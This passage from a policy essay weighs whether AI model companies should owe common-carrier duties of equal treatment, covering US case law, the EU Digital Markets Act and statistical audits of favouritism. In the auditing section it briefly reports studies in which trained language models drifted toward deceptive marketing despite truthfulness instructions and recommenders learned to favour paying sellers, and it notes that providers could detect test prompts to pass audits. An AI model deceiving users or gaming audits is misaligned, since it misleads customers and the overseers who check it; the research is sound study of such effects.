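Opponents of such a duty can point out that no company leads the market for long. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI had half of business spending on model APIs at the end of 2023, but 27 percent in 2025, when Anthropic had 40 percent and Google 21 percent. If developers can switch providers that quickly, they may not need a regulator.

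Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which comes first in its ranking, so other data would be welcome. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. In December 2025, it published an analysis with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. That suggests a less concentrated market. But the analysis counts tokens instead of dollars, and people who choose a service that makes switching easy are more likely than most to switch models. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

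GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have identical list prices in the standard, batch and fast tiers, as the table above shows. The match could result from close competition or from each company watching the other's price list. The same price per token doesn't necessarily mean the same price per task, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can do as much damage as a long one. If only one company has the best model for six months, a startup that loses access during those months may lose its customers for good. They go too far in suggesting this could be worse than an ordinary monopoly, since an excluded startup can at least expect another supplier to catch up. But access to other models did not fully protect Windsurf, which already offered several companies' models when Anthropic cut it off and still lost some frustrated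 users.

Open-weight models offer better protection, because their developer can't slow down or cut off a copy that runs on someone else's computers. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models. This hardly matters to a company that sorts invoices, but a coding company whose competitors have the best model will notice the difference within days. Open-weight models can also come with conditions. Ramzanali and Rajan mention that Meta has required its heaviest users to sign licence agreements.

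### Would a duty discourage investment?

A company has less reason to spend billions on a better model if its competitors' products can use that model on equal terms. This is a serious objection to the bill's clauses on bundles and scarce capacity, which could limit what a company earns from its own products. It is weaker against the general ban, because the bill doesn't cap prices. A provider could still charge enough to recover its training costs, as long as it charged similar customers alike.

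Ramzanali and Rajan argue that the duty would encourage investment by companies that build on AI models. About half of the startups in two recent groups at Y Combinator, a well-known startup investor, were building AI applications, most of them on other companies' models. Those startups would have more reason to invest if success didn't put their access to the models at risk. Nobody has measured either effect. The net neutrality studies can't settle the question, because their findings conflict even for internet service.

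The duty applies to companies that offer a model to others, so a company that finds it too burdensome can also stop selling access and use the model only in its own products. Railways could hardly do this, because they needed other people's freight to pay for the track. An AI company with a popular chatbot could do it more easily, which is a good reason to keep the duty narrow.

### When safety requires selective access

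Some models are useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's price list includes one model for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, both under the heading "Trusted Access". A rule forcing OpenAI to sell these models to every customer at the listed price would be reckless.

Equal treatment doesn't require a company to give every customer the same access. Carriers could always refuse dangerous passengers, and a laboratory with trained staff and secure computers isn't in the same position as an anonymous buyer. But a model company can also use safety as an excuse to refuse customers. An AI company's judgment of whether a competitor is trustworthy deserves more suspicion than a steamboat owner's judgment of a passenger's character.

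Companies could publish their requirements, apply them to affiliates and competitors alike, and give a refused customer reasons and a chance to appeal. In an emergency, they would need to act before giving reasons. Some details would have to stay secret so that criminals couldn't prepare for the checks, but a regulator could see those details in confidence.

The requirements should also be clearly connected to risk. Maginative's *OpenAI Introduces 'Flex Processing'* reported that customers in OpenAI's lower spending tiers had to verify their identity to use its o3 model. There is some basis for this distinction, since a company may know its large customers better, but high spending is poor evidence that a customer has good intentions.

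### Models that nobody outside can buy

A duty to treat customers alike has no effect on models that a company doesn't sell. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models much more powerful than those they sell, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

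If Anthropic used such a model to improve Claude Code, Windsurf could not complain under the draft bill that it had received worse terms than another customer. The bill might apply if Anthropic put the new model directly into Claude Code and sold outsiders only the old one, because it covers "version availability". But a court would still have to accept that an in-house product counts as a customer.

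Forcing a company to sell a model that its own staff consider unsafe would be a bad way to close this gap. Structural separation would address the competition problem more directly by barring developers of leading models from businesses that depend on those models. It would also be far more drastic, since it could require OpenAI to give up ChatGPT.

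## Could an AI system legally be made a common carrier?

An American legislature could probably require the operators of junctions, networks and AI models to treat customers alike, as common carriers must. Courts are unlikely to impose this duty without a new law. In June 2026, for example, an Ohio appeals court refused to declare Google's search engine a common carrier. Rules about what an AI assistant recommends face the strongest constitutional objection, because the recommendations may count as the operator's own speech.

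### Four tests of who is a carrier

American lawyers disagree about what makes a business a common carrier. Some look at whether it holds itself out as serving everyone. Others look at its market power, the public's dependence on it, or any privilege the state has given it, such as a legal monopoly.

Each test gives odd results on its own. The first would cover a tailor who serves anyone who walks in, but tailors aren't carriers. A market-power test would miss an innkeeper with a rival across the road, though innkeepers owed the duty for centuries. A test based on public dependence would cover bakeries, which nobody treats as carriers. The privilege test would leave out Chicago's grain elevators, which the Supreme Court let Illinois regulate in *Munn*.

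Ray argues that courts have confused two separate bodies of law. One covers innkeepers and businesses that offer to carry people or goods for anyone, without bargaining over each job. The other covers businesses that have accepted a privilege from the state, such as public money or the right to dig up streets. In Ray's view, a natural monopoly doesn't bring a business under the second body of law, because the state didn't grant the monopoly.

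In 1891 an Oregon court held that a water company that had dug up city streets to lay its pipes had to supply every property along those streets. But in 1855 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had reasoned that the public would have no more claim to a railway built on its owner's land than to any other private improvement.

The two groups also had different extra duties. A traditional carrier had to pay for lost goods even if it had been careful, a rule meant to keep carriers from conspiring with thieves. A business with a state privilege had no such liability, but the state could regulate its prices. A court that declared an AI company a common carrier would have to decide which of these duties applied to it.

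Ray's rule is clearer than most alternatives. But Ray derives it from how judges would have identified a carrier in 1791 and 1868, when the states ratified the Bill of Rights and the Fourteenth Amendment. That history gives legislators today no reason to ignore a company's power over its customers just because the company owes nothing to the state.

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the old test for a public utility as one of family resemblance. Public utilities tend to be services that people need for other activities, in markets where competition works poorly. Over the years they have included blacksmiths and insurers as well as railways. A leading AI model could plausibly qualify under this test, but judges can easily disagree about whether a service resembles earlier public utilities.

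For ordinary economic regulation, the choice of test for common carriers matters less than it once did. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about milk prices, the Supreme Court abandoned the idea that legislatures could regulate prices only in a special class of businesses. So a legislature can require equal treatment from a company that isn't a carrier by any test. The tests still matter when someone asks a court to impose the duty without a statute, and may matter when a company objects that the duty violates its freedom of speech.

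### Justice Thomas's 2021 concurrence

In April 2021 the Supreme Court disposed of a moot case about President Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed but wrote separately about the platforms' power. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Justice Thomas on Controlling the Tech Giants* quotes his main suggestion, that some digital platforms are "sufficiently akin to common carriers" or places of public accommodation for legislators to regulate them similarly.

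Thomas discussed both market power and holding out. He argued that alternatives do little to disprove market power unless they are comparable, since a traveller could always avoid a toll bridge by swimming the river. A startup that loses access to the best AI model and has to use one several months older could make the same argument, though the older model is a much closer substitute than swimming is for a bridge.

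In his concurrence, Thomas also responded to free-speech objections. He wrote that a law affecting speech is valid if it would have been permissible at the founding. Because English and American law had long limited a carrier's right to turn people away, similar limits on platforms might escape close constitutional scrutiny, especially if the company could still speak and did not have to endorse anyone. *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, interprets the opinion as not claiming that platforms are generally carriers already.

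No other justice joined the concurrence, and it binds no court. But Florida enacted a law on social media platforms the next month, and Ohio sued Google in June.

### Ohio's suit against Google

Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, accused Google of using its search engine to steer people to its own products. In the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Files Landmark Lawsuit to Declare Google a Public Utility* (2021), Yost compared Google to the owner of a railroad, who has to "treat everyone the same". A county judge let the case proceed in 2022 but ruled for Google in August 2025. MLex's *Google not a common carrier, Ohio state court judge rules* (2025) reports that the judge ruled this way because Google selects what users see at every stage, which a carrier does not do with what it carries.

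The state appeals court agreed on 8 June 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Andrew King's opinion. Under Ohio's common law, a common carrier must transport people or property for hire and offer to serve everyone alike. King held that Google does neither. He described producing search results as "curation and synthesis, not carriage". Google makes each page of results as a new product from its own index, whereas a parcel or telephone call arrives much as the sender handed it over.

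On the duty to serve indifferently, King reasoned that courts have traditionally reviewed a carrier's rates, whereas Google charges searchers nothing. Google's dominance didn't change the result, because *Munn* lets legislatures regulate powerful businesses but doesn't authorise courts to create new kinds of carrier.

King's stronger point is that Google makes its own product. The point about rates is weaker because much of a carrier's duty had nothing to do with price, such as the railways' duty to take goods in order of arrival. Google also has paying customers, its advertisers.

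The ruling probably protects AI assistants too, since a chatbot does even more than a search engine to compose its answer. Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reports that Judge King wondered at the April hearing whether a win for Ohio could open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation. In *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, Goldman (2026) calls the ruling "thorough and persuasive" but thinks someone may still try the same theory on AI answers. Goldman doubts that Ohio will keep going, because Yost has since left office.

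### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

A 2021 Florida law limited large social media platforms' ability to ban political candidates. A Texas law from the same year barred them from removing or demoting posts based on viewpoint. Both states defended their laws partly by arguing that the platforms were common carriers. As Ray recounts, one federal appeals court rejected that argument and blocked most of Florida's law. Another upheld the Texas law, though only one of its judges relied on the common carrier argument.

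In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set both decisions aside because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan also advised the lower courts that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, as a newspaper does with its opinion page or parade organisers do when they choose who marches. She wrote that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of views.

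In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the majority didn't mention common carriers. Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering the doctrine, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the argument deserved serious treatment. According to Hudson (2024), Alito also dismissed most of Kagan's opinion as "nonbinding dicta".

Several passages in *Moody* leave room for equal-treatment rules. The Supreme Court recalled that law schools had to admit military recruiters, because a school that hosts job interviews isn't speaking. It added that a business may be expressing itself in one of its functions and not in another, and it left open the status of feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Even a rule that affects expression can survive. The Court upheld a requirement that cable companies carry local television stations because it accepted that local broadcasting might otherwise collapse.

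### How four AI systems fare

The table applies the tests to four mediators. The answers are typical ones, since much depends on the operator and the place.

| System | Open to everyone? | Delivers what customers hand over? | Hard to avoid? | Privilege from the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction controller | Yes | No, the cars move themselves | Yes | Yes, control of public roads |
| Network traffic manager | Yes | Mostly | Often | Yes, cables under streets or radio licences |
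| Model company's request queue | Largely | No, the model writes something new | Depends on the task | Usually none |
| Assistant's recommendations | To users, but not to every seller | No | Depends on how easily users switch | Usually none |

Under Ray's approach, a private company that runs a city's junctions would owe the duty of equal treatment because it controls public roads, even though it carries nothing.

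An internet provider resembles a telephone company, and Ray classes it as a business with a state privilege. An internet provider's AI system therefore fits the historical tests best, but the Sixth Circuit's broadband ruling prevents the federal communications regulator from treating it as a carrier.

The request queue is harder to treat as a common carrier. On the Ohio court's reasoning, a model company isn't a carrier, because the customer sends a question and receives newly created text. Most model companies also resemble the Pennsylvania railway on private land. Many data centres get tax breaks, but the public-money cases Ray cites concerned taxes that the public paid towards a railway or a tunnel. A tax exemption on servers probably doesn't create the same bargain.

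A better argument for the duty distinguishes how long requests wait in the queue from what the AI system says in its answers. Making one startup's requests wait two seconds and another's ten expresses no opinion about either startup. In that respect, running the queue is more like the law school providing interview rooms than a newspaper choosing what to print on its opinion page.

An AI assistant accepts questions from any user, but its operator has never offered to recommend every seller's products. Sellers would therefore struggle to show that the operator had held itself out as serving them.

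Dickinson (2024), in *Beyond Social Media Analogues*, warns against settling such questions by analogy, because online platforms do too many different things to match any one precedent. This seems right for a company like Google, which runs a network, a search engine, a model and an assistant. That variety is a reason to write duties for particular functions instead of declaring whole companies to be carriers.

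### Why free speech matters most for recommendations

The operator of an AI system that controls a road junction can obey an equal-treatment rule without changing what anyone says. Such a rule would change what a shopping assistant says, because its message consists of which products it chooses and how it describes them. For example, a rule requiring equal prominence for similar kettles would make the operator recommend one it would rather leave out.

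Courts have not settled whether an AI system's answer is anybody's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the First Amendment protects people who use an algorithm to carry out their own editorial decisions. AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech Savvy Justice Barrett* describes her doubt about whether this protection covers a platform that lets a large language model determine what is "hateful", since the model's judgment may be too distant from any human decision. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Operators can reply that they train and instruct their models carefully, and that users have their own right to receive the answers.

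Rules about payment are easier to defend than rules about content. American broadcasters, for instance, must tell listeners when someone has paid them to play a song. Courts also give advertising less protection than political speech, and none if it is misleading. A legislature could therefore probably require assistants to disclose paid recommendations, and perhaps ban secret ones. A general duty to treat all sellers alike in the assistant's answers would be much harder to defend.

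Network operators have made free-speech arguments too. In 2017 Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the net neutrality rules violated internet providers' right to choose what they carry. Two colleagues answered that the rules covered only providers that promised access to everything, so they would not cover one that openly sold an edited service. That is a good answer, but it means a company might avoid the duty by advertising a different service.

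### The property objection

A company that has to serve someone loses part of its right to decide who uses its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms. The Court distinguished businesses that are already open to the public, so a company that sells access to its AI model at published prices would have a weaker claim to compensation.

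A Florida power company had chosen to rent space on its utility poles to cable companies, and in 1987 the Supreme Court held that capping the rent was not a physical taking. The Court left open whether forcing a utility to accept a cable company in the first place would be one. By analogy, requiring a model company to treat its existing customers alike looks safe from a takings challenge, and somewhat safer than requiring it to accept new ones.

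Opponents can also object that the duty is unfair to a company that asked the public for nothing and took all the risk. Justice Field made a similar objection in *Munn*. Supporters reply that customers build businesses around the service because the company invited them to, and that these customers also bear risk.

### Statutes, agencies and state law

A new federal statute is the most secure way to make an AI system a common carrier. Congress can require equal treatment without imposing the common law's other duties, and it can define which services are covered. But it can't remove a company's constitutional protections by labelling it a carrier. Ray makes this point, and *Moody* gives no reason to doubt it.

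An agency can make an AI system a common carrier only if an existing statute gives it the authority, and since *Loper Bright* courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law themselves. In other cases it has required clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic importance. An agency that tried to apply the Communications Act of 1934 to AI models would probably fail on both grounds. Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly, so a new statute should name the body that decides which customers are similarly situated.

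States can pass their own laws, but the Ohio court suggested that federal policy might override a state's attempt to treat search engines as common carriers, because they are "information services". The Ninth Circuit had taken nearly the opposite view of state broadband rules when it let California's net neutrality law stand. A state AI law would face the same unsettled question of whether federal policy overrides it, and different duties in different states would be awkward for a model that runs on the same servers for everyone.

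### The limits of antitrust law

American antitrust law rarely requires a company to deal with its competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), an AT&T customer complained that Verizon did a poor job of filling competitors' orders for access to its local telephone network in order to keep its own customers. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not require Verizon to share the network, although telecommunications law did. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms.

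The main exception comes from a 1985 case. A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at the full public price. In *Trinko*, the Court described the case as "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability.

Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf looks more like *Aspen* than *Trinko*, because Anthropic had been selling to Windsurf voluntarily. But Windsurf would first have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, or was close to getting it, even though OpenAI and Google sold competing models. Antitrust law would help a driver at a junction even less, because it protects competition, and a driver who waits longer than a neighbour usually isn't competing with anyone.

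### Licences and publicly run systems

A government that controls something a company needs can attach conditions to it. Before a 2008 spectrum auction, the Federal Communications Commission required the winner of one large block to let customers use the devices and applications of their choice. Verizon bought the block and in 2012 paid $1.25 million to settle an investigation into whether it had blocked apps that share a phone's connection. A city could likewise put an equal-treatment clause in a contract to run a road junction, without anyone having to decide whether the contractor was a common carrier.

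In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a much broader licence. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she describes a law that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, partly modelled on bank charters. The terms she lists include safety testing and separation from large technology companies. They do not include a duty to treat business customers alike, though Congress could add one.

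A company might then object that the government had created the privilege by first banning the business. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that California could not require truckers who hauled fruit under one private contract to take on a common carrier's duties as a condition of using the roads. The case predates *Nebbia*, so it is uncertain how far it limits economic regulation today.

When a public body runs the system itself, the Constitution applies directly. An Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that she could sue for unequal treatment even though she belonged to no disadvantaged group. A city that secretly favoured one delivery firm at its junctions might face a similar claim. If the city sold priority openly, the policy would probably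 survive a legal challenge, because the city needs only a rational reason for it.

A private contractor might not be bound by a duty of equal treatment. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that a private non-profit running New York's public-access television channels was not subject to the First Amendment, even though the city had chosen it to run them. A city that hires a company to run its road junctions should therefore write the duty into the contract.

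### How Europe avoids the question

Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper without finding that it carries anything or holds itself out to the public. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets the user thresholds for three years running and has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion. A company that meets these thresholds must notify the Commission, which then normally has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that it is not a gatekeeper despite meeting the thresholds, and the Commission can designate a company below them after an investigation.

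This is faster and more predictable than five years of litigation over whether a search engine resembles a traditional common carrier, such as a ferry. But the Act covers only ten listed kinds of service, which include virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models as such. Size also doesn't measure a company's power to control access. A company that ran every junction in Bilbao could make any driver in the city wait, but it would have far fewer than 45 million users.

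## How could anyone tell whether an AI system favours those who pay?

An outsider can detect large or crude favouritism with a few hundred well-designed tests. Detecting small preferences can take tens of thousands of observations, often of traffic that only the operator can see. Researchers have caught mobile networks slowing down video, but studies of Amazon's search rankings have reached opposite conclusions about whether Amazon favours its own brands.

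### Innocent reasons for unequal service

Suppose the startup that checks contracts for lawyers learns that a competitor gets answers half a second sooner from the same model. The model company may be favouring the competitor, or the competitor's requests may all begin with the same long instructions. Many model companies use prompt caching, which speeds up replies by storing the processed form of a recent prompt and reusing it when another prompt starts the same way.

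In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured differences in response speed from outside. They sent 17 providers prompts made of random letters, some new and some repeating an earlier prompt, and timed the start of each reply. With 250 timings of each kind and a test with a false-alarm risk of one in 100 million, they found caching at eight providers. Outsiders can therefore detect a large difference in speed with a few hundred timings, but the timings alone don't show whether anyone intended it.

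Faults can also affect some customers more than others. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints came from three unrelated product changes, and that each affected different traffic at different times. During earlier complaints in 2025, Anthropic blamed three bugs and, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), denied ever reducing quality because of demand, but customers had no way to check this.

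*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* found that three leading AI assistants named their favourite brand or other entity in 70 to 76 percent of 207 responses, whoever was asking. A strong preference for one kettle maker in an assistant's recommendations is therefore poor evidence that the maker has paid.

### How a system can learn to favour payers

A system that earns commission may learn to favour payers without anyone telling it to. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) models a recommender that estimates the revenue from each set of products it could show and picks the set with the highest estimate.

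Suppose the maker of kettle A pays an assistant's operator $4 per sale, and 10% of users buy the kettle when the assistant recommends it. The maker of kettle B pays $2, and 15% of users buy it when it is recommended. The operator earns an average of 40 cents each time the assistant recommends A and 30 cents each time it recommends B. A system trained on revenue will learn to recommend A, although more users want B.

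In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers in simulated markets. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar drift in commercial training, where a model trained on how well advertisements performed tended to write longer and longer text until its developers added a penalty for length. Length is easy to notice, but a drift towards the businesses that pay most might go unnoticed unless someone compares results for businesses that pay different amounts.

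Self-preferencing can also arise when no revenue is involved. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o which company's model it was and asked it to rate job candidates and products. It rated those associated with that identity higher in all 12 comparisons, though the differences were small.

Sometimes favouritism may show only in the wording of an answer. In the book experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues found that models told to persuade wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about others. They also added warnings or caveats to the other books much more often. Without the instruction to persuade, the descriptions hardly differed. An auditor could therefore compare word counts and warnings as well as positions in a list.

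### Neutral Inference

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) contains the most specific proposal for auditing AI models. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Besanson and Celani worry that a model company could hold back competing products by giving them slower answers, more refusals or fewer features while charging everyone the same price.

Their proposal, Neutral Inference, would apply only to a service that meets three conditions:

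- Other companies' products rely on it, and switching would require substantial re-engineering or make those products worse, costlier or less compliant with the law.
- The company that controls it also sells products that compete with its customers' products.
- That company can disadvantage competitors by means other than price.

Such a company would then have three duties. It would have to serve similar customers as well as it serves its own products, allowing for real differences in cost and risk. When its model chooses among outside tools or shops, the company would have to record which were eligible, which the model chose, and whether commercial relationships influenced the choice. It would also have to offer similar customers non-discriminatory terms and a fast way to settle disputes.

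An auditor would repeatedly measure delays and refusals for the company's own products and for similar customers, comparing requests of the same kind, in the same region and on the same service tier. The measurements would include the 95th and 99th percentile delays, which only 5 percent and 1 percent of requests exceed. The auditor would flag a sustained gap above, for example, 15 percent over seven days unless the company had documented an objective reason. Besanson and Celani would add temporary orders when an audit finds discrimination, and penalties tied to revenue from inference.

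Focusing on delays and refusals is sensible because neither appears in a published price list. But Besanson and Celani present no data from a real service, so there is no evidence of how often ordinary operation would exceed 15 percent. The company's own product may be faster because it runs in the same building as the model. Besanson and Celani would control for this, but the auditor would need to know a lot about the company's systems to do so.

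A fixed threshold also permits any gap just below it. Besanson and Celani warn of "small, persistent degradations", but a 15 percent threshold would let a company make competitors wait 14 percent longer indefinitely. The threshold would work better as a trigger for questions than as a definition of discrimination.

### How many requests an audit needs

Suppose a model company refuses 2 percent of requests from its own product and 2.3 percent of requests from the contract-checking startup. The startup's rate is exactly 15 percent higher. An auditor wants no more than a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the true rates are equal (5 percent significance), and an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap if it is real (80 percent power). The usual formula for the number of requests needed in each group is:

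n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.023. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The bracket is about 0.0421 and the squared gap is 0.000009, so n is about 36,700. The table gives the result for other gaps.

| Refusals, own product | Refusals, startup | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
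| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% | 2.3% | 36,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.23% | 374,000 |

A startup that sends 1,000 requests a day would take more than five weeks to send 36,700. It would send only 7,000 in the proposed seven-day window, and with 7,000 requests on each side of the comparison, the auditor would miss this gap more than three times in four. Refusals tend to come in bursts when the service is busy, so a real audit would need more data than the formula gives.

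A still smaller customer might set off false alarms. With 1,000 requests a week and a true refusal rate of 2 percent, it should expect 20 refusals. In about one week in five, it would get 24 or more by chance, which is over the 15 percent threshold. An audit that relied only on the threshold would flag about 20 out of 100 such customers each week, even if the company treated everyone the same.

The startup's main obstacle is that it can measure only its own half of the comparison, because the refusals for the company's own product are in the company's records. Money is a smaller obstacle, since 36,700 requests with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out would cost about $1,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price.

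Pooling data from 40 similar startups could give a regulator enough requests within a day, but it would dilute the evidence if the company was holding back only one of them. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) deals with a similar problem in tests for padded answers, which make customers pay for extra tokens. It adds up the three most suspicious of 20 results instead of averaging them all, since a provider may pad only some answers.

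### Does Amazon rank its own brands higher?

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded 228,281 search results through a browser extension used by 184 American shoppers. Within the same search, Amazon's own brands appeared about 6.2 places higher than other products. After adjusting for price, ratings, delivery and other visible features, the researchers found an advantage of 3.8 places. They could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and those differences might justify the remaining advantage.

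*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) used more than a million daily observations to measure how visible each product was across Amazon's whole marketplace in Germany, France and Britain. Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 percent less visible than comparable products from other companies. In a separate comparison of identical products, those with Amazon as the default seller were significantly more visible in only one of eight samples.

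Both studies may be right, since they covered different countries and measured different things. But they also had to decide which features justify a higher position. Jürgensmeier and Skiera's comparison of sellers adjusted for sales rank and Amazon's Prime delivery. If Amazon's earlier favouritism had increased a product's sales, adjusting for sales would hide part of that favouritism, but ignoring sales would make a popular product look favoured. More data can't settle whether to adjust for sales, because that depends on which customers are similarly situated, which is an old legal question.

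Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, avoided much of this difficulty by measuring a change in search rankings. He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 Amazon sites, collecting over 8 million results. In October 2023, a month after the European Union designated Amazon a gatekeeper, Amazon's brands fell by about ten places relative to other products, while other major brands did not move. About three quarters of the change came from a shift in which products Amazon included in the first three pages of results.

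Products rarely become less attractive worldwide in a single month, so this is strong evidence that Amazon changed how it treated its own brands. It can't establish how much favouritism there was before, or whether any remained. Amazon described its rankings as unbiased in its March 2024 compliance report.

### Why throttling is easier to prove

Wehe, the throttling-detection app described earlier, compares a recording with a disguised copy, so its researchers didn't have to find two similar products. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019), the app counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and average speeds differed by at least 10 percent. It repeated the test before telling the user.

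A weak signal can still cause a false alarm on one phone, so Li and colleagues also pooled tests by provider and service. Only 144 of the 2,735 providers had enough tests. Of these, 39 treated the two streams differently. At 30 of the 39, many tests clustered at a fixed speed, such as 1.5 megabits per second, which is good evidence of a deliberate limit. The researchers could not explain the other nine. They also ran their own tests with SIM cards from the four largest American mobile companies, and the results agreed with those from users.

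Wehe can miss throttling too. Khandkar and Hanawal (2021), in *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection*, tested the traffic Wehe replays on commercial traffic-management equipment. The equipment did not recognise encrypted streams as the services they imitated, so a network that slowed the real service might not slow the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the app can't detect congestion at the points where networks connect, the problem Netflix had with Comcast.

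Wehe also cannot prove which network on the route is responsible. Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues added simultaneous tests from two servers whose routes meet inside the customer's network in *Localizing Traffic Differentiation* (2023). On four of five mobile networks, this traced the slowdown to the customer's provider in more than 89 percent of tests. The false-alarm rate was around 5 percent under difficult conditions, which is low enough to start an investigation but high for imposing a fine.

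### Testing an assistant from outside

An AI assistant is harder to test this way because an outsider can't choose its sponsors. Wu and colleagues could pick the sponsored airlines at random for each trial because they wrote the models' instructions. An outside auditor who knew when a business started paying could instead look for a change at that date, as Waldfogel did.

Small mistakes can also invalidate a test. When Maier and colleagues repeated Wu's experiments, they used another language model to grade the answers and at first limited it to 64 tokens. This cut off the grader's output before it reached a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, when the original results implied about 65 percent. In another test, the grader's input included the model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and the grader wrongly counted this as telling the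 user about them. A company accused on the basis of such a test could reasonably ask to see the code.

The auditor must also test the service that customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared shopping answers from ChatGPT's public interface with those from its API. On average, the two shared only 12 percent of the websites they cited. Testing through the API would be cheaper but might miss favouritism that affects ordinary shoppers. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and treat them better, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends tests that resemble normal use.

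### Records, published terms and the burden of proof

A regulator with access to the operator's logs could avoid many of these problems. *An Internet-Wide Analysis of Traffic Policing* (Flach, Terzis and colleagues, 2016) studied how networks limit traffic using 270 billion packets from the servers of one large content provider, far more than volunteers with a phone app could collect. A model company's logs could similarly show the time, customer, delay and outcome of every request without revealing the text of the prompts.

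Logs of a learned preference may show only that the system scored kettle A higher than kettle B, so the regulator would also need a saved copy of the system. The regulator could then rerun the same requests with the two kettles' commissions swapped, much as Wehe replays a disguised video. If the recommendations changed, payment must have influenced them. If they stayed the same, the system might still have learned during training to prefer brands that usually pay more, so the regulator would have to examine the training data too.

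Keeping and inspecting such records would be expensive, and the operator could falsify them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking random requests by verifiable computation, which lets a provider prove that it ran the model it promised. In one test, this caught between 5 and 10 percent of the requests that a dishonest provider had run on a cheaper version, with an estimated false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. This detection rate is enough to expose repeated cheating, but the method checks only which model ran, so it can't show whether some users' requests waited longer than others'.

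Published terms are cheaper, but they don't prove that the operator follows them, and publishing detailed ranking rules helps sellers manipulate the ranking. Publishing commissions also doesn't remove the motive for favouritism. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform where sellers compete by offering commissions, and the platform earns more when favoured treatment is more likely to produce a sale.

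A law could also make the operator prove that a gap has a good reason. European equal-pay law has a precedent. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell why they earned what they did. It held that once women showed they earned less than men on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning suits an AI company that holds all the records.

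The objection to making operators explain unequal treatment is that an honest operator may be unable to explain what a learned system does, and would have to pay for experts whenever a customer complained. A fair rule would apply only to large gatekeepers, and only after a complainant, or a regulator with pooled data, had shown a sustained gap in treatment. A formal test might need 36,700 requests, so a small startup could start the process only if the law accepted less evidence.

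### Separating the gate from the businesses behind it

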